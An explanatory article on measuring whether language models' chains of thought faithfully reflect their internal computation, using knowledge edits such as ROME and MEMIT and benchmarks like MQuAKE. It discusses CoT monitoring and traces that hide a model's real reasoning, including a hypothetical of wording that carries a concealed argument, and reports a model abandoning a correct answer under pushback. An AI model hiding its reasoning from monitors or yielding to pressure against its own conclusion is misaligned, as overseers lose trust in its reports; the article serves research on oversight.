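# Testing chains of thought with knowledge edits

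## Chains of thought, direct answers and edited facts

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A user can have the model answer a question without writing anything first, which gives a *direct answer*, or let it write out its working before it answers. Researchers call that working a *chain of thought* (CoT), or the trace. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a sum about a juggler's 16 balls. Eight of them, or half, are for golf, half of those eight are blue, and the model has to work out how many blue ones that makes. The direct answer is just "4". With a chain of thought, the model first writes that there are 8 golf balls and that 4 of them are blue, then gives its answer.

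For some years, people got a chain of thought from a model by putting a few worked examples in the prompt or adding "Let's think step by step". Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought without being asked. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Much of this training for DeepSeek-R1 was reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers that a simple program could check. Wang and colleagues see no obvious structural difference between most reasoning models and earlier chat models.

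However the question is asked, the network does a great deal of arithmetic between reading it and producing the next token. This arithmetic, none of which is written out as text, is called the *latent computation*. A direct answer comes from the latent computation alone. When a model writes a chain of thought, the latent computation also produces every token of it, and the network reads those tokens back as it continues. Researchers disagree about whether the chain of thought accurately describes how the model reaches its answers.

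Models can now do substantial tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working this way, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same analysts had expected, from data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by about 2028. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, uses this ability as one of two imperfect proxies for how hard it is to oversee a model through its chain of thought, and concludes that this oversight will get harder as models become more intelligent.

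Developers typically have one AI system monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning in which it plans them (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A chain of thought that misrepresents the model's internal computation can therefore mislead the monitor. The institute found in pre-release tests that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had anticipated in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

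### Two kinds of faithfulness

Reasoning is usually called faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. A convincing chain of thought can still be unfaithful, because it can be orderly, sensible and correct in every line without describing how the network reached its answer.

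Researchers compare a chain of thought with the model's latent computation by changing one thing and watching what else changes, since English text can't be matched line by line with a very large quantity of numbers. What they learn depends on where they make the change. On this basis, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, distinguish contextual faithfulness from parametric faithfulness.

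Suppose a model is asked "In which country is the Space Needle?" and writes that the Space Needle is in Seattle, that Seattle is in the United States, and that the answer is therefore the United States. The question is a *two-hop question* because answering it requires two facts in sequence. The item that links them, here Seattle, is not named in the question and is called the *bridge entity*.

*Contextual faithfulness* is how far the final answer depends on the written reasoning. To test it, an experimenter replaces the first sentence of the reasoning with "The Space Needle is in Paris" and lets the model continue. If the final answer changes from the United States to France, it depended on the text, but if it stays the same, the replacement had no effect.

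*Parametric faithfulness* is how closely a model's written reasoning matches the knowledge that produces its answer, which is stored in its weights (the numbers set by training, also called parameters). To test this, the experimenter leaves the text unchanged, edits the weights so that the model no longer connects the Space Needle with Seattle, and asks for a direct answer. If the model stops answering "the United States", the written reasoning included a fact that the model's internal computation relies on. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it another way, perhaps through a direct association between the Space Needle and America that doesn't involve Seattle.

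A model can have one of these properties without the other. For example, it might always take its final answer from whatever the trace contains, and so pass the contextual test every time, even though it would use different knowledge to answer the same question directly.

### Tests that change the prompt or the trace

The best-known early tests did not change the model's weights. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added a bias to the prompt and checked whether the trace mentioned it. Wang and colleagues describe one version in which every worked example in the prompt had option (A) as its right answer, and another in which the user said the answer was probably A but that they were curious what the model thought. One test item asked whether "LeBron James took a corner kick" is a plausible sentence (James plays basketball, and corner kicks are part of football). Models often moved towards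 the favoured option, their accuracy dropped, and their traces typically did not mention the bias.

That is good evidence that the trace omitted something in the prompt that changed the answer. However, the method needs a known bias to look for, and it doesn't show what produces the answer when nobody has planted one.

Lanham and colleagues altered the trace itself. They took a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had fine-tuned as an assistant, gave it eight multiple-choice tests, and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, about four sentences long on average. Then they interfered with the text in four ways:

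- They cut the trace short after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They had a language model reword the trace, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information.
- They replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, in case the extra tokens helped merely by giving the network more room to compute.

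In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its original chain of thought, the model multiplied the two figures and got the correct answer, 7.2%. When the experimenters changed the 24% to 20% in that text, the model calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%, so its answer to this question did depend on the text.

The results varied widely across the eight tests. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions it did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the model had settled on an answer before writing anything. Rewording made little difference to accuracy and the dots brought no gain, so neither information hidden in the phrasing nor extra computation seems to explain why chains of thought helped this model.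 The tests where answers depended most on the chain of thought were not always those where it improved accuracy most. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the model scored 42% without a chain of thought and 43% with one, but its answers depended on the content of the chain more than on any other test except AQuA.

On most tasks, larger and more capable models scored as less faithful in these tests. Wang and colleagues list some later studies that found the same trend and others that found larger models more faithful. They suggest that the measure may be unreliable, because a strong model can often reach the right answer despite a wrong or incomplete trace. Such a model looks unfaithful on a test that counts unchanged answers simply because it is good at the task.

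Tutek and colleagues make the same point much more forcefully, and it is why researchers turned to changing the weights. Deleting a sentence from a trace removes it only from the text. If "The Space Needle is in Seattle" is deleted, the model can still answer "the United States", because the fact about Seattle remains in its weights and the latent computation can supply it again. The answer could therefore stay the same whether the sentence was irrelevant or stated the very fact the model was using.

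A changed answer is just as hard to interpret. A false statement in the prompt can overturn an answer that a model otherwise gets right every time. If a model answers "France" after reading "The Space Needle is in Paris", it may only have followed that sentence, and the experimenter has learned little about how it would have answered without it. Tutek and colleagues call the whole approach "inherently flawed" as a measure of faithfulness and argue that it instead measures whether a model's answers are consistent with its own text.

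That criticism seems right about parametric faithfulness but too harsh as a general verdict. Lanham and colleagues offered each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure and did not present any of them as conclusive. The contextual question is also worth asking for its own sake. On AQuA the model scored 28% without a chain of thought and 43% with one, so it presumably needed the text to solve a fair number of those problems, and anyone reading the trace would have seen reasoning that affected the answer. The method cannot tell a decorative sentence from one that duplicates knowledge in the weights, because that requires changing the knowledge.

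### How to change a fact

A *knowledge edit* is a deliberate change to one fact that a model holds. The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit is meant to replace the object with a new one, such as Paris.

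It helps to know roughly where in the network such a fact sits. A transformer, the design behind most language models, is a stack of layers. It represents each token as a list of numbers called the hidden state. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, then a small two-stage network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately and adds its result.

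To find which hidden states matter most when a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a factual prompt and recorded all its hidden states. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, so that the model would tend to lose the answer. They then repeated the noisy run, restored a single hidden state to its clean value, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP's contribution at that token recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token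 of its name.

ROME rewrites one of those MLPs. It treats the second of the MLP's two weight matrices as a memory: a vector that stands for the subject goes in (the key), and a vector that carries facts about the subject comes out (the value). To store a new pair, ROME replaces the matrix $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

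The symbols have these meanings:

- $W$ is the matrix before the edit and $\hat{W}$ the matrix after it.
- $k_*$ is the key for the Space Needle.
- $v_*$ is the value that makes the model continue with "Paris".
- $Wk_*$ is what the old matrix returns for that key, so $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap that the edit has to close.
- $C$ is a summary of the keys that the layer ordinarily receives. If those keys are the columns of a matrix $K$, then $C = KK^{T}$, which the experimenters estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text.
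- $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C$, and the raised $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row.
- $\Lambda$ is the gap, scaled so that the correction comes out at the right size.

A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, hence the name. The new matrix returns $v_*$ for the key $k_*$, because the fraction cancels and $\hat{W}k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k$, which is small as long as $k$ has little in common with $k_*$ after $C^{-1}$ reduces the weight of the directions that ordinary keys share. Among all the matrices that return $v_*$ for the Space Needle, this one changes the existing memories least, in the least-squares sense.

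The experimenter still has to find the two vectors. For the key, ROME runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", records the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the name, and averages the results. It averages over different texts because the vector varies with what comes before the name.

ROME finds the value $v_*$ by gradient descent. It tries a vector as the MLP's output at that token, then adjusts it in repeated small steps that improve a score. One part of the score rewards a high probability of "Paris" after the prompt. The other penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after the edit changes its location. The search doesn't change the weights. Once ROME has $v_*$, it uses the arithmetic above to update them.

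ROME's update does not depend on the transformer architecture, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. ROME changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. If an edit makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, that edit will not make the model name the Space Needle when someone asks for a Paris landmark. Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them.

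Their follow-up, MEMIT, edits many facts at once. It uses the same key–value model of memory but adds new pairs in a batch, finds the weights that best fit old and new pairs together, and spreads the change over several middle layers instead of one. Both methods require facts written as triples, which makes them awkward to use on chains of thought, where a step can be any sentence. Tutek and colleagues tried both, found that they handled paraphrases poorly, and instead used *unlearning*, which trains a model to lose a chosen piece of knowledge.

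Plain fine-tuning is older and less targeted. The experimenter trains the model a little further on the new statement until "Paris" becomes the likely continuation, without relying on a theory of where the fact is stored. For comparison, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer and stopped early, and in a stricter variant they also limited how much any one weight could change. Other researchers fine-tune on many invented documents that assume the new fact is true.

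The simplest way to edit a fact is to write the new version, such as "The Space Needle is in Paris", into the prompt before the question. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. With many edits, a program can keep the new facts in a list and insert only the relevant ones. These edits are easy to make and undo, although longer prompts make each answer slower. The drawback for testing faithfulness is that the old fact remains in the weights. The test therefore shows what a model does when the prompt conflicts with its stored knowledge, rather than what it would do without that knowledge. Tutek's objection to deleting sentences from a trace applies here for the same reason.

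### Four checks on an edit

Experimenters need to know whether an edit worked before they draw conclusions from the edited model. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses four checks that have become fairly standard. The Space Needle can serve as an example for all four.

*Reliability* is whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. For example, the model should now complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris". If it does not, the edit has failed, and we cannot conclude anything from an unchanged answer elsewhere.

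*Generalisation* is whether the model still gives the new answer when the wording changes. For example, "Which city would I have to visit to go up the Space Needle?" should also get "Paris". This matters a good deal for chains of thought, because the model generates its own wording and may never reproduce the sentence that the experimenter edited.

*Specificity*, or locality, is whether facts unrelated to the edit stay the same. For example, Pike Place Market should still be in Seattle. Questions about similar facts like this one are the most informative, because an edit is more likely to affect those facts than, say, the boiling point of water.

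*Portability* is whether the model uses the new fact to answer questions that depend on it. The model should now answer "In which country is the Space Needle?" with "France", though the edit didn't mention France.

For three of the checks, the score is the share of questions on which the model gives the intended answer. Specificity, as Ren and colleagues define it, is the share on which the edited model gives the same answer as the unedited one. Improving the score on one check can lower the score on another, as the results of Meng and colleagues on GPT-2 XL show. They tested thousands of deliberately false facts. An edit passed the first two checks if the new object became more probable than the old one, and it passed the check on neighbouring subjects if the old object remained more probable. All figures are percentages.

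| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with capped changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Plain fine-tuning inserted the new fact but also changed many related ones. A model taught this way that the Space Needle is in Paris would also place much else in Seattle there. Limiting the weight changes protected related facts, but the edit then often failed when the original sentence was reworded. ROME did well at inserting the new fact, preserving related facts and making edits that held when the wording changed.

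These figures overstate how well the methods work, because they only require "Paris" to be more probable than "Seattle", and a model can meet that test without ever writing "Paris". Ren and colleagues let edited models generate their answers freely and had another language model judge the meaning. They also tested newer models, including an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On that model, a single ROME edit scored 36% for reliability, 42% for generalisation and 18% for portability. A system that looked up the new fact and put it in the prompt scored 85%, 84% and 42%. ROME's specificity was 3%, while the prompt-based system scored 15.5%, the same as the unedited model. The published specificity scores evidently count correct answers, despite the formal definition. By that standard, the prompt-based system did no harm, while ROME lost most of the unedited model's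 accuracy.

Even the prompt-based system, which had the new fact in plain view, was much weaker on portability. Portability is also the check most likely to depend on how the question is asked. If the model must name the country immediately, it has to get from the Space Needle to Paris and then to France in its latent computation, without writing anything down. If it can reason first, it can write "Paris", read it back, and then work out the country.

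## What a disagreement between the two answers can show

Suppose a model has been edited to place the Space Needle in Paris. When asked which country the Space Needle is in, the model answers "the United States" if it responds immediately, but "France" if it reasons first. These two answers alone don't show that the written reasoning conceals how the model really answers.

### Two runs, three observations

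After an edit, the experimenter asks the model the same question in two separate runs. In one, the model answers directly. In the other, it writes a trace and then answers, so the experimenter can record both the conclusion the trace reaches and the answer that follows it.

*Across-run divergence* means the direct answer differs from the answer the model gives after a chain of thought, as in the Space Needle case. *Within-run mismatch* means the final answer differs from the conclusion of the chain of thought just before it. If the model writes that the Space Needle is in Paris and that Paris is in France, but then answers "the United States", that is a mismatch whatever the direct answer was.

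The answer a model reaches in its trace sometimes differs from the one it gives. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked reasoning models questions, then challenged their answers for eight rounds without offering new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C on a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", it worked through the question again in its trace and concluded C, but answered D. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, when this model first abandoned a correct answer, its trace still reached the correct one about half the time. With its thinking mode off, this happened 13% of the time on one set and 15% on the other.

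Li and colleagues identified the trace's conclusion by having a language model read the trace without seeing the question or the correct answer. Comparing the wording of traces is a poor substitute for this method. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The paired traces were 96% as similar to each other as traces that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer.

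A mismatch isn't always a fault. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* that a trace may contain correct intermediate conclusions but end with a wrong one. A model that departs from that ending can be more accurate, but its answer is still harder to predict from the trace.

### Why divergence is not unfaithfulness

Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in their head may guess 400, then get 408 when they work it out on paper. The written working accurately shows how they reached 408, even though their earlier guess was different.

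The same can be true of the edited model. Its direct answer may come from a stored association between the Space Needle and America that the edit did not change, while its reasoned answer follows from the "Paris" it has just written. In that case, the trace is faithful to the run that produced it, and the model reached its direct answer in a different way.

Agreement between the two answers doesn't establish that the chain of thought is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network uses something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. A model like this could answer 95 with or without written working, and the working would still omit part of the computation.

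Researchers have read agreement between the two answers as a warning sign that the chain of thought doesn't affect the answer. As Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) explain in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Lanham and colleagues scored unfaithfulness by how often a chain of thought left the model's answer unchanged. If disagreement were also taken to show that the chain of thought hides something, no result could count in its favour.

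Much of this testing assumes that the question determines the trace and the trace alone determines the answer. In the LessWrong post *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that this causal chain is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness.

An answer's dependence on the chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to explain the answer accurately. It isn't necessary because the latent computation might settle the answer and also produce an accurate record of how it did so, which is likely when a question is easy for the model. It isn't sufficient because the answer could depend on the text in a way no reader can see. For example, a model might write that the answer is A because of B, while the choice of words carries a hidden argument that the answer is A because of C. The answer would depend entirely on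 the text, but the visible argument would not be the reason for it.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) don't accept the first half of this. In *Correlation or Causation*, they treat the simple chain as the ideal and call the trace unfaithful when the answer depends on the instructions but not on the trace. GPT-4's accuracy on addition barely changed when they replaced its reasoning with random reasoning (99.8% to 99.4%), but fell to 82.6% when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. On multiplication, random reasoning cut its accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%. These results show clearly where the answer depended on the written reasoning, but they don't show that the original working for the additions was inaccurate, and on this point nostalgebraist seems to be right.

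If one latent process produces both the answer and an accurate trace, a successful knowledge edit should change the direct answer and the reasoned answer together. Both would also change if the trace were a rationalisation of an answer the model had already reached, so agreement between them can't distinguish the two cases. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024), an earlier paper on these causal structures, notes that a trace with no causal connection to the answer is hard to detect until the two become inconsistent.

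### Four outcomes and what could explain them

Each answer can reflect the old fact or the new one, which gives four outcomes. Several explanations are open for each.

| Direct answer | Answer after a chain of thought | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | The edit failed. Or it took hold, but the model doesn't use the new fact in questions that depend on it. Or the model has a route to the old answer that bypasses the edited fact. |
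| Old | New | The model can combine the two facts only in writing. Or its direct answer uses an old association that the edit missed. Or the wording of the trace brings up the new fact and the wording of the question does not. |
| New | Old | While reasoning, the model recalls the old fact from elsewhere in its weights. Or it recognises the new fact as false and corrects it. Or the edit works only when the model must answer at once. |
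| New | New | Both runs use the edited fact. Or the edit has merely made "France" a likely word after any mention of the Space Needle. |

Chance variation can also produce either mixed outcome. Some answers fit neither fact (a model might say "Italy"), and experimenters should count those separately because they may be a sign that the edit did wider damage.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, in effect demand full portability, meaning that every answer that depends on the new fact should reflect it. Only the last row of the table meets that standard. Because the standard concerns consistency, a model that answers "the United States" directly and "France" after reasoning fails it, even if its trace accurately describes how it reached "France".

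An unchanged answer is especially hard to interpret. When Tutek and colleagues unlearn a reasoning step and the direct answer stays the same, they may have missed the route the model uses, the model may have several valid routes, or the trace may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness.

### Measuring the gap

For a set of $n$ edited questions, let $a$ be the number on which both answers are new, $b$ the number on which only the answer after reasoning is new, and $c$ the number on which only the direct answer is new. The effect of the edits on each way of answering is the share of questions that get the new answer:

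$$E_{\text{direct}} = \frac{a+c}{n}, \qquad E_{\text{CoT}} = \frac{a+b}{n}.$$

The gap between them is

$$G = E_{\text{CoT}} - E_{\text{direct}} = \frac{b-c}{n},$$

and the divergence rate is

$$V = \frac{b+c}{n}.$$

Reporting both the gap and the number of questions on which the two answers differ is useful, because opposite changes cancel in the gap. If a model gives the new answer to 50 questions only after reasoning and to another 50 only when answering directly, the gap is zero even though the two answers differ on 100 questions.

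Neither figure means much without a baseline, since models give conflicting answers even without an edit. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 unedited models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the text that originally preceded them, so the facts were evidently in the weights. Yet without thinking, the same models could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of the facts. With thinking, models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

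The experimenter should therefore ask the unedited model the same questions, both directly and after reasoning. This gives a baseline divergence rate, $V_0$, and a baseline gap, $G_0$, which is the share of questions the model gets right after reasoning minus the share it gets right directly, judged by the original facts. The differences $V - V_0$ and $G - G_0$ are rough estimates of what the edits added.

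### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter edits facts that 200 two-hop questions depend on. For simplicity, every answer after the edits fits either the old fact or the new one.

| | New answer after reasoning | Old answer after reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New direct answer | 70 | 16 | 86 |
| Old direct answer | 64 | 50 | 114 |
| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |

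The edits changed 67% of the answers after reasoning (134 of 200) and 43% of the direct answers (86 of 200), a gap of 24 percentage points. The two answers differ on 80 questions (64 + 16), or 40%.

Before the edits, the model answered 176 questions correctly both with and without reasoning, 20 only with reasoning, and 4 only without it. Its two answers therefore already disagreed on 24 questions, or 12%, and reasoning already had an 8-point advantage in accuracy. After the edits, the disagreement rate was 28 points higher and reasoning's advantage was 16 points larger.

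Subtracting one rate from the other can hide changes in individual questions, though. Some of the 24 pairs of answers that disagreed before the edits may agree afterward, while other pairs that agreed may now disagree. Suppose 18 of the 24 still disagree. Then 62 of the 80 disagreements are new, and they come from the 176 questions on which the two answers used to agree, a rate of 35%. Counting these changes question by question is better than using the difference between the two rates.

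Is the imbalance between 64 and 16 just luck? McNemar's test, which Fu and colleagues use on their own paired answers, looks only at the questions where the two answers differ:

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(64-16)^2}{64+16} = 28.8.$$

If the new fact were equally likely to appear in either answer alone, a value above 3.84 would occur about one time in twenty. So the experimenter can say with some confidence that, after the edits, the new facts appear more often when this model reasons in writing.

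Suppose the experimenter also reads the traces and finds 9 within-run mismatches, 4 among the 80 divergent questions and 5 among the 50 where both answers are old. On the other 76 divergent questions, the trace reaches the same conclusion as the answer that follows it, so it would be wrong to say that 40% of the traces are unfaithful. Comparing the two answers would not have revealed the 5 mismatches on questions where both answers are old.

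Even the corrected gap of 16 points may simply reflect difficulty in recalling the edited fact. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models store rare facts nearly as often as popular ones but are much worse at recalling them. A newly edited fact may be like a rare one, stored but hard to recall unless the model writes something first. The original facts about a famous tower would then be too easy a baseline, and true facts that the model has trouble recalling would be a fairer one.

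### From divergence to a hidden route

To get from a divergence to the claim that the trace hides how the model answered, one needs something like the following argument:

1. The edit replaced the old fact in the model.
2. The direct answer comes from the latent computation alone.
3. The edit caused the two answers to differ.
4. If the two answers respond differently to the edit, different internal routes produce them.
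5. The route behind the direct answer also helps to produce the answer that follows the trace.
6. The trace leaves out or misdescribes that route in a way that matters.

Therefore, the trace is unfaithful.

Experimenters can check premise 1. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025), which fine-tunes models to give new answers to questions, tests each edit by having the model complete "The correct answer is (" without a chain of thought. It also tests unrelated knowledge, with and without a chain of thought, and finds it almost unchanged. For a two-hop question, the experimenter should ask for each fact separately, both with and without a chain of thought. If the edited model names Paris as the Space Needle's city only after reasoning, the edit works better with a chain of thought than without one, and the two-hop question adds little to that finding.

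Premise 2 is less reliable than it looks, because many models reason in writing even when told not to. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models still gave long answers about a third of the time, and many of these contained reasoning. A stricter method is to write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off within 16 tokens.

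The method used to get a direct answer can greatly affect the measured benefit of a chain of thought. With Qwen4-Max's reasoning mode off, a chain of thought improved its accuracy on competition mathematics by 2.7 points over the direct answers it gave on request, but by 16.0 points over forced ones. Only 4 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed constrained the direct answer. An experiment on edited models that only asks for a short answer could miss most of the gap. Forcing is also risky, because one model's answers showed unusual changes when the experimenters began its reply for it.

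Premise 3 needs a measure of noise as well as the baseline described above. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forces answers at successive points in a trace. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer briefly changed and then changed back about three times per trace, without any edit. Repeating each kind of run on the unedited model would show how often its answers differ by chance. It would also help to know whether any change to the weights has the same effect as the edit. Bentham and colleagues suggested a suitable control in 2024, which is to edit the knowledge behind a reasoning step and compare the effect on the answer with that of changing random parameters.

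Psychologists and neuroscientists have long experience with premise 4. They call it a dissociation when damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability and spares another. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which applies this logic to neural networks, warns that a single dissociation isn't always conclusive. A double dissociation, in which damage elsewhere impairs the second ability and spares the first, is stronger evidence for separate systems. But *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI* (2014) explains how a single process could in theory produce a perfect double dissociation between two brain regions, if activity in each region rises and falls differently as demands on the process increase.

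A language model could likewise use one recall process in both runs. A trace gives that process more attempts and different cues, so recall may succeed there and fail in the direct run. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that showing a component affects behaviour does not show what it does. They add that the result of an intervention partly reflects how the rest of the network responds to it.

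In the Space Needle case, the two answers count against premise 5. If the route behind the direct answer had also controlled the final answer, the model would have answered "the United States" both times. It answered "France" after reasoning, so something else controlled the answer in that run, quite possibly the text of its reasoning. The old route may still have had some influence, but the difference between the answers isn't evidence that it did.

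A within-run mismatch is better evidence for premise 5 because it shows that the answer departed from the trace in the same run that produced both. It still doesn't identify the cause. In 84% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues examined, the correct letter was the most probable next token just before the model gave its wrong answer, which doesn't fit well with the idea that an old answer determined the output throughout.

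Premise 6 depends on how much a trace has to include. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful trace: its steps affect the conclusion, the conclusion really depends on them, it discloses all the critical causes, and its reasoning is sound. They don't require it to report every internal computation, and they describe a trace that omits a latent shortcut as "lossy, not false". *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies two other tests to traces that failed a faithfulness test because they didn't mention a hint in the prompt. One test replaces the trace with dots, and the other is the unlearning method of Tutek and colleagues. Either test can count such a trace as faithful, because the answer may depend on the reasoning even when the trace leaves out the hint.

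## New facts that models combine only in writing

If an edited model answers "the United States" directly and "France" after reasoning, one possible explanation is that it can combine the two facts only when it writes out its reasoning. Several experiments fit this explanation. In others, the edit changes the model's direct answers but not the answers it gives after reasoning.

### Edited models on MQuAKE

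In *MQUAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark that tests edited models on *multi-hop questions*, which require two or more facts in sequence. They took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept only those in which GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall every fact. Then they edited one or more of the facts and asked a question whose answer should change as a result.

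One question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters in. The real answer is Emeryville, where Pixar is based. The edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The database lists the university as Watt's employer, so the right answer becomes Beijing. A second set of questions uses real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as a new British Prime Minister.

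The researchers compared fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a separate network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change in the weights. They asked each question in three wordings and counted the case as correct if the model got any of them right. The table gives the percentage of cases GPT-J got right, judged by the original facts before editing and by the new facts after.

| Method | Counterfactual edits, direct | Counterfactual edits, CoT | Real updates, direct | Real updates, CoT |
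|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 40.5 | 39.5 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 8.0 | 11.7 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 7.4 | 19.9 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 7.0 | 11.8 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

On the real updates, GPT-J could recall every fact that ROME or MEMIT had edited, but it answered almost none of the multi-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought. Reasoning first raised its score to 11.3% with ROME and 4.8% with MEMIT. GPT-J scored much higher with MEND, both with and without a chain of thought, and reasoning first also more than doubled its score.

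Some of that improvement is unrelated to editing. Unedited GPT-J gained 12.5 points from a chain of thought on the real updates, slightly more than the 11.0 points it gained after ROME. The counterfactual set allows a cleaner comparison, because a chain of thought made little difference to the unedited model. On that set, ROME cut direct accuracy by 82% and accuracy with a chain of thought by 50%. The pattern is weaker in Vicuna-7B, a chat model, which gained 5.2 points from a chain of thought after ROME and 5.9 points without an edit.

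Zhong and colleagues concluded that these editors hard-code a new fact without integrating it with what the model knows. Their alternative, MeLLo, doesn't change the model's weights. The model splits the question into smaller ones, writes a tentative answer to each, and checks it against a stored list of edits before moving to the next. When the list held the edits for only one case at a time, GPT-J got 38.9% of the counterfactual cases right, about what it had scored on the original facts. So GPT-J could apparently reason with new facts as well as with old ones if it received them in writing, step by step.

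However, the model's scores before editing may overstate how well it combines facts. GPT-J might answer "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" from a sentence in its training data that names the spouse, without working out who the Prime Minister is. Editing who the Prime Minister is would then not change that answer. To test whether a model can combine two facts, an experimenter needs facts that nobody has put together in writing before.

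### Two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 triplets, each naming a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing.

For 450 triplets, the *demonstrated* set, they fine-tuned the model on both facts and on the question that joins them ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"). Some training examples answered this question directly, and others answered it after a short chain of thought. For the remaining 243 triplets, the *undemonstrated* set, the training data contained the two facts in separate documents and never the joining question. With 30 paraphrases of each item, the training data came to 68,580 question-answer pairs. They used the undemonstrated set to test whether the model had learned a general way of answering such questions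 from the demonstrated set.

The researchers tried this on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. With a chain of thought, they also did well on the undemonstrated two-hop questions, although GPT-4o unexpectedly did worse than GPT-4o-mini. Without one, all four scored at chance.

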